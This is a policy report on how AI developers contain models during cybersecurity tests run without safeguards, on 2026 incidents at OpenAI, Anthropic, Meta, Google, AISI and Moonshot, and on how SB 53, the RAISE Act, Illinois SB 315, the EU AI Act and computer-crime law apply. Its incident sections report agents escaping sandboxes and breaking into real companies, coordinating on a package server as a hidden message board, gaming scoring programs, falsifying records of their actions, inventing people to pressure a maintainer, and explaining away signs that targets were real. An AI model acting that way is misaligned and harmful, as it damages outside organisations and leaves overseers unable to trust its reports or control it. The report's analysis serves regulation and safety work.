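# Safe testing of AI models: government standards or penalties for failed containment

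## Why AI models are tested without safeguards, and how governments can regulate the tests

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each new model before releasing it. Some of these tests measure how well a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network, and testers often run them with the model's safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and refusals that restrict a model after release. Without them, the main protection for outsiders is containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep the model from affecting anything outside the test. In 2026, models from several developers reached real systems during such tests. Governments can set standards for how developers run tests, penalise developers whose containment fails, or do both.

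### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do, whereas an alignment evaluation tests whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two because a model can be dangerous even when it behaves exactly as intended, for instance when it follows a malicious user's instructions.

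The standard example in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of secret information, the "flag", on a computer, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one version in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that the flag is on another machine on the network, and let it use any method. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step without waiting for a person.

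Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, so testers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used both to test an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

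Developers use such results to decide how to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual procedure among the frontier developers that belong to the forum. A company sets a capability threshold, tests whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. The test has to come before the final safeguards because its result determines how strong they need to be.

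Testers turn existing safeguards off because a model that refuses to attack gets the same test score as one that cannot. If a filter stops a 32-step attack at the second step, the testers learn that the filter works but not whether the model could complete the other 30 steps. Users may later find a way around the filter, and the danger would then depend on the model's underlying ability.

"Switched off" can mean several things. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, the models ran without the usual monitoring or classifiers (separate programs that detect and block misuse), but they kept the safety training that shapes their own behaviour. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too. OpenAI (2026) said that for a test in which models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and left out the classifiers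 it uses in its products. Anthropic says that measuring a model without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### The sandbox and who runs it

The main tool of containment is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a model can act freely. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the model itself runs outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command to run code, a control program called Inspect sends the command into the sandbox and executes it there.

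AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops it from breaking into the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which outside systems it can reach. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another, as a test at AISI showed in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's internal systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had given the agents access to the open internet, to match what a human attacker would have, and some agents used it against real people and organisations.

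Much of the later argument depends on the network axis. A sandbox with no network connection has no route to the internet. Engineers call a system "air-gapped" if it is physically cut off from other networks. A restricted connection lets through some traffic and blocks the rest. OpenAI's test used a restricted connection that let the models install software packages only through an internal server, which fetched and stored the packages for them. This is convenient because a model often needs ordinary software tools to do its task. But it also makes containment depend on the server's security, and OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the server.

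A sandbox that is meant to be offline can still be connected to the internet. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, the model had no internet access according to its instructions, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. AISI has since moved from open towards restricted internet access. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls among the changes it made before resuming most of its evaluations in the autumn.

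Three kinds of organisation take part in these tests:

- The developer builds the model, decides which safeguards to remove and runs many tests on its own machines.
- Outside evaluators build or run tests for developers. Irregular, a security company, supplied the environment with the open connection. METR and Apollo Research are independent evaluators that study, among other things, what models can do without human help.
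- Government testers include AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department.

One test can involve all of these at once, or pass between them. In a notice about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) reported one incident at Irregular and another at AISI. The sandbox at Irregular should have been closed, while the internet connection at AISI was intentional. In both cases, one organisation's model was running in another's sandbox. Anthropic traced its own open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A containment rule therefore has to specify whether the model's owner, the sandbox's operator, or both are responsible for containment.

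Outside testers also have little formal standing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, as saying that companies grant access to unreleased models voluntarily and that evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

### Why rules at release come too late

Rules that take effect when a model reaches the public come too late to govern most tests run without safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had settled a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. The scheme lets the US government assess a model in the 30 days before release. TechCrunch's *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk* noted that this would not address containment failures, which happen earlier. A developer could cooperate fully with the government's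 assessment after months of running the same model in an insecure sandbox.

Before the incidents, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had described the gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which examines "internal deployment", or making an AI system available only within the company that develops it. They warned that policymakers who consider only external release leave a serious blind spot. They also read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Whether a law covers internal deployment may therefore depend on how a court interprets "deploy". Testing is hard to fit under even the broad interpretation, because the tester runs the model to find out what it does and is not yet using it for work.

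After the incidents, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) also called for safeguards on risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as on public releases. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made a similar point in a post that Axios quoted: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests in which the operator has reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. The agency advises organisations to limit the agent's permissions, use credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. Because this is only advice, a government that wants to require these measures, or penalise organisations that lack them, has to decide what kind of rule to use.

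### Methods, results or the company's own plan

Regulations can differ in when they take effect and what they address. A government can act before anything goes wrong, by setting requirements, inspecting test environments or demanding approval in advance, or it can wait for a failure and then impose a fine or let injured parties sue. The rules can address the company's methods, the results it achieves, or the plan it writes for itself.

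To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer runs a capture-the-flag exercise in a sandbox whose only permitted connection is to an internal package server. The danger is that the model escapes and damages a hospital's patient records.

A **prescriptive rule** specifies which measures the company must take. It might require an engineer to confirm before every run that this sandbox connects only to the package server.

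*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) defines a **performance rule** as one that specifies the end goal "without stipulating how the firm should achieve it". For AI testing, such a rule might require that no action taken in the sandbox affect any computer outside the test.

A **management-based rule** requires a company to write its own safety plan, follow it, and keep records showing that it did. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* examines such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Under a rule like this for AI testing, the developer's plan would describe how it will contain the model in the sandbox.

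In practice, the first two kinds overlap. The Mercatus Center cites a US court that said in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. Likewise, if cutting the network connection is the only reliable way to meet a performance rule, the rule effectively requires it. Writers also use the terms inconsistently. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses high-level principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and notes that other writers have called regulation by such principles performance-based. A principle that broad gives an engineer much less guidance than a ban on effects outside a particular sandbox.

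Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, classifies rules by whether they require an action (means) or an outcome (ends), and by whether they target one particular cause of a problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). Prescriptive rules fall under micro-means, and performance rules fall under micro-ends. Management-based rules fall under macro-means, because planning is an action but the plan has to cover the whole problem. He puts general duties and liability under macro-ends, because the law requires a company to avoid causing harm without specifying how.

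### Penalties for harm and penalties for weak containment

Liability means that whoever causes harm has to compensate the injured party, and it has two main forms. Under **negligence**, a developer pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. The hospital would have to prove, for example, that the developer left open a connection that a careful developer would have found and closed. Under **strict liability**, the developer pays even if it took reasonable care. The hospital would need to show only that the model escaped the sandbox and damaged the hospital's records. Courts have long applied this standard to activities such as blasting with explosives.

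A regulator imposes an **administrative fine** for breaking a rule. The money goes to the state, and nobody has to sue. A regulator could fine the developer for skipping the check of the sandbox's connections, even if the model never left the sandbox.

People who call for "penalties for failed containment" may mean penalties for harm done or penalties for weak containment. A penalty for harm depends on what happened to the hospital, while a penalty for weak containment depends on the state of the sandbox and can apply even when nobody has been harmed. The table shows four possible outcomes of the example, assuming that the law makes no exception to the performance rule for developers who took reasonable care.

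| What happened | Negligence | Strict liability | Fine under the prescriptive rule | Fine under the performance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked, a second connection was open, and the model never used it | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody checked, and the model reached an outside computer but did no damage | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody checked, and the model damaged the hospital's records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
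| The developer took all reasonable care, but the model used an unknown flaw in the package server and damaged the records | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The second row is a near miss, a containment failure that caused little harm but could have caused much more. The developer owes nothing under liability because there is no loss to compensate, even though the same open connection could let the next model do serious damage. In the last row, by contrast, the developer owes no fine because it followed the prescriptive rule, but under strict liability it must still pay for the hospital's loss. A fine under a management-based rule is hard to show in the table because it depends on what the developer's plan said about checking connections and whether the staff followed it.

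Policy writers sometimes group performance rules, fines and liability as outcome-based accountability, because all three can hold a company to results without dictating its methods. This grouping hides the difference between the second and third rows. A proposal to make developers "pay when containment fails" might compensate the hospital, or it might let a regulator fine a developer whose model accessed one stranger's computer without harming it.

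## What went wrong in the 2026 tests

Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI each disclosed that AI models had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. An American security firm reported a milder case involving a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Most of the details come from the organisations that owned the models or ran the tests, and Anthropic revised its account within weeks.

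### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave it to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. It intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, without direct internet access. But the agents shared the internal package server, and isolation failed there. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report on 26 August:

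- 26 May: Agents in training runs have reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team sees this kind of access and also sees an agent using the package server as a message board.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- 4 July: The agents' heavy use of the package server causes an outage. The next day, responders find evidence of an administrator-level compromise and take the server offline.
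- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after blocking the weaknesses it knows about. A day later, agents are on the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw.
- 11–13 July: Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion.
- 19 July: An alert about unusual account activity prompts OpenAI to investigate. The next day it links the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and stops the tests.
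- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role to the public.

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. When it announced the intrusion, it did not yet know which model was behind it, according to a chronology by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI noticed nothing until eight days after the compromise began, and its first sign of trouble came eight weeks before it disclosed the incident.

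The early warnings did not reach the right people. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published the same day, uses "should have" instead of "could have".

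OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the system as it stood in late August, after the company had studied the incident, so it may overstate what the July version would have caught.

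The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face described the attack in a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) covered in late July, so the evidence of harm does not come only from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed in an update on 28 July that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

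METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that a defect in the test had made impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. OpenAI's figures support this. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

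The two accounts differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications. Testers reconstruct incidents largely from such transcripts, so this finding matters for the other cases too.

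The independent review had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier events in training. Almost everything the public knows about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

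OpenAI has since shut down the research model and removed the package server from its research sandboxes. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement-learning training where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 27 June, the on-call staff had let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

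### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

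Anthropic says neither company knew that a misunderstanding between them had left Irregular's sandboxes connected to the internet. Checking every connection before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The three incidents did different kinds of damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
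- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

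In July, Anthropic judged all this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour.

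Anthropic's full assessment followed in September. The company called the behaviour misaligned and named two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

The new judgement rests partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they acted differently. Mythos 5 continued when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had looked better in July because it stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was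 a real company and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The difference between the July and September views matters for containment. If the failure was purely operational, closing the connection fixes it. If a model also discounts signs that its targets are real, it may do similar damage whenever another sandbox fails. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models were willing to about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems, and still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been offline as intended.

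The September assessment also added a fourth incident. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. This had gone undetected for about seven months, and it brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

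METR agreed to investigate all four incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the sandbox. It built a program that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet use in real time, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to keeping sandboxes offline by default and verifying this before every evaluation. It asked them to confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model which targets are in scope, and monitor runs as they happen.

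Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model, Muse Spark, internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Irregular said this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

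Google's case became public last, although it predates the attack on Hugging Face. In May, during a test at Irregular, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had stopped each time it realised it was inside a real company, and that Google had made sure the three companies knew. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July (The Straits Times, 2026, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). If so, Google knew for about seven weeks before the public did.

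OpenAI had a separate incident at Irregular, which brings the number of developers affected there to four. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems, and it promised a white paper on how to contain models during cyber tests.

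### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, but had not told them what they were forbidden to do online.

The test compared seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious attempt, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent.

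The harmful actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Later that day, the institute disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. Of the testers that published dates, AISI discovered a model's harmful actions soonest after they began, even though it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time.

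AISI's decision to allow open access is harder to defend. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The first of the 19 actions came four days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

Agents at AISI misbehaved in about 8% of runs, while Anthropic's first review found incidents in about 1 run in 23,500. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour, because AISI's agents had open internet access and were attempting a very hard challenge, and Anthropic's first review missed at least one case.

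AISI also found that, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the permitted scope. Many of OpenAI's agents likewise had impossible tasks, and in two of Anthropic's incidents the model turned to the internet after failing to reach its fictional target. But some of AISI's agents did the same things when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so being stuck does not fully explain the behaviour.

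AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also plans an independent review by METR.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 6 August, the American company Frontier Security said that Moonshot's flagship model, Kimi K3, had escaped from a test environment developed by AISI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The sandbox blocked most websites but allowed a short list used for maintaining software packages, including GitHub, a code-sharing site where the model found the answers to the test. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) reported that Moonshot declined a Chinese business newspaper's request for comment.

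Kimi K3 cheated but did not attack anyone. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the sandbox had a flaw, but argued that the model had exploited the flaw because it lacked the guardrails of other advanced models. AISI called the company's claims about the sandbox inaccurate and irresponsible. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (量子位, 2026) reports that AISI's testing software is a free toolkit that users have to configure for their own needs.

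The model used a connection that the settings allowed, so this looks like a configuration error on the tester's side. Its cheating is still evidence about how it behaves, but much weaker evidence than breaking into a company would be. The case also shows that a developer may have no control over containment. Moonshot makes Kimi K3 openly available, so others can test it in sandboxes that Moonshot has never seen.

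### The failures by type

The table compares the cases. "Delay" means the time from the first known harmful act to its discovery by the tester or developer.

| Case | Intended containment | Type of failure | Who noticed, and delay | Who was harmed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet; software through an internal server | Unknown software flaws and ignored warnings | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI, after eight days | Hugging Face; holders of accounts on four other services | 21 July |
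| Anthropic, at Irregular | No internet | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, after up to seven months | Three organisations, plus outside parties in the January case | 30 July; fourth incident in September |
| AISI | Isolation from AISI's own systems; open internet | Deliberate access | AISI, after about three days | No harm found, though agents targeted real people | 4 August |
| Meta, at Irregular | No internet | Misconfiguration | Irregular notified developers in late July; delay unknown | One company | 5 August |
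| Google, at Irregular | No internet | Misconfiguration | Irregular notified developers in late July; about two months | Three companies | 18 September |
| Moonshot, tested by Frontier Security | Internet blocked except for listed sites | Misconfiguration (disputed) | Frontier Security; delay unknown | Nobody | 6 August |

Misconfiguration is the most common type of incident, but the count can mislead. Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's one and Google's three all happened in environments built by the same supplier, Irregular, which attributes the Meta and Google cases to the problem that Anthropic found. These eight cases are better evidence of how far one supplier's mistake can spread than of eight separate lapses.

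Deliberate access applies only to AISI. Its sandbox worked as designed, and the mistake lay in what the designers had chosen to allow.

Unknown software flaws played a part only at OpenAI, where ignored warnings did too. The agents reached Hugging Face through a flaw that nobody had known about, but by then OpenAI had received three warnings about the same server. The team that saw the message board in May did not get word of it to the people who later needed to know. In June, responders investigated the alert and let the run continue. In July, OpenAI took the server offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests two days later.

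## What existing law requires of developers who test models

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California had a frontier AI law in force and the European Union had imposed duties on developers of the most capable models. Neither set a minimum standard for sandboxes. Both rely mainly on safety plans that developers write themselves and on reports of serious incidents. California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out most intrusions that injure nobody. Older laws on computer crime, negligence and consumer protection also apply to tests, and after the incidents state officials relied mostly on consumer protection law.

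### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the threshold depends on training, the law applies to a model long before its release. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A management-based rule in SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but not the containment of models under test. The cybersecurity topic concerns the theft of an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The topic closest to containment is risk from a company's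 internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but SB 53 does not specify whether a test counts as internal use.

A developer can therefore choose how much containment to promise. If it promises offline sandboxes in its framework and its staff leave a connection open, California can penalise it for breaking that framework. The same open connection probably breaks no rule in SB 53 if the framework never mentions sandboxes.

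The framework also needs to address only catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A sandbox escape meets this definition only if it could lead to harm on that scale.

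Developers must also publish a report on each new model when they "deploy" it. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Anthropic could therefore give Irregular an unreleased model for evaluation without publishing this report.

The duty to report incidents covers four types of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
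- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

An intrusion that injures nobody cannot meet the first or third definition, and it meets the second only if it does more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception definition can cover a near miss. A model that goes through an open connection and copies a stranger's database has not necessarily deceived its developer, so the developer may not have to report the incident.

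A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot use one to find out whether a company reported a particular incident. The office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027.

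The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on an early public accusation by a watchdog group, which said OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

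*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In this view, companies know most about the technology and should design their own safety practices, while government bodies check their claims. Though sympathetic to the law, the report concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

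### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident. Neither was in force during the 2026 incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
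| Reaches models before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required level of containment | None beyond the developer's own framework | Same | Same |
| Intrusion that injures nobody | Reportable only in cases of deception that show increased catastrophic risk, or damage above $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing a reasonable belief | 72 hours from establishing a reasonable belief |
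| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, had a broader definition of a "safety incident". It was based on demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and one of its examples was a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. That definition could have covered a near miss. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amended act uses California's narrower definition.

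New York could still obtain more information. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. This power concerns information and does not clearly allow the office to set standards for sandboxes. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which would matter if a model escaped from a supplier's sandbox.

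Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The state's emergency management agency will administer it in consultation with the attorney general, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks and assess their internal controls. An auditor could find, before any model escapes, that a developer has neglected a promise about containment.

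Neither the New York act nor the Illinois act lets injured parties sue for a violation. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

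It is unclear how far these duties apply before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory and fits an accidental escape poorly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

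The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is broader. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The two positions are compatible for a model that eventually reaches the European market, because its developer has to show that it managed the risks during development, but they are hard to reconcile for a research model that the developer never intends to release.

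The Code's security chapter includes something close to a containment measure. Signatories must guard against insider threats, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, and the listed measures include sandboxes. But these measures are meant to protect the weights, and a sandbox could do that while still letting the model attack someone else's server.

The Act's reporting rules are broader than those in the American state laws. Its definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law as well as death and injury. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after learning that their model was involved. A developer could therefore have to report a damaging intrusion even if nobody is hurt, provided the Act covers the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed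 the Code in 2025. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far above the American states' limits for a single violation. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

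### Computer crime without a human intruder

Computer-crime laws protect Hugging Face and similar victims whether or not an AI statute applies, but they were written for human intruders. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company is liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the intruder is its autonomous agent.

The main obstacle to prosecution is intent, because the Act's central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would need a human whose intent the law could attribute to the company. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into only the test's own target computers.

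A 1991 ruling by a federal appeals court helps the prosecution a little. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a self-copying program that spread much further than he expected. The court upheld his conviction and ruled that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. Someone who launches an autonomous program can therefore be guilty even if they did not expect its effects. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the developers had tried, however badly, to keep their models out of them.

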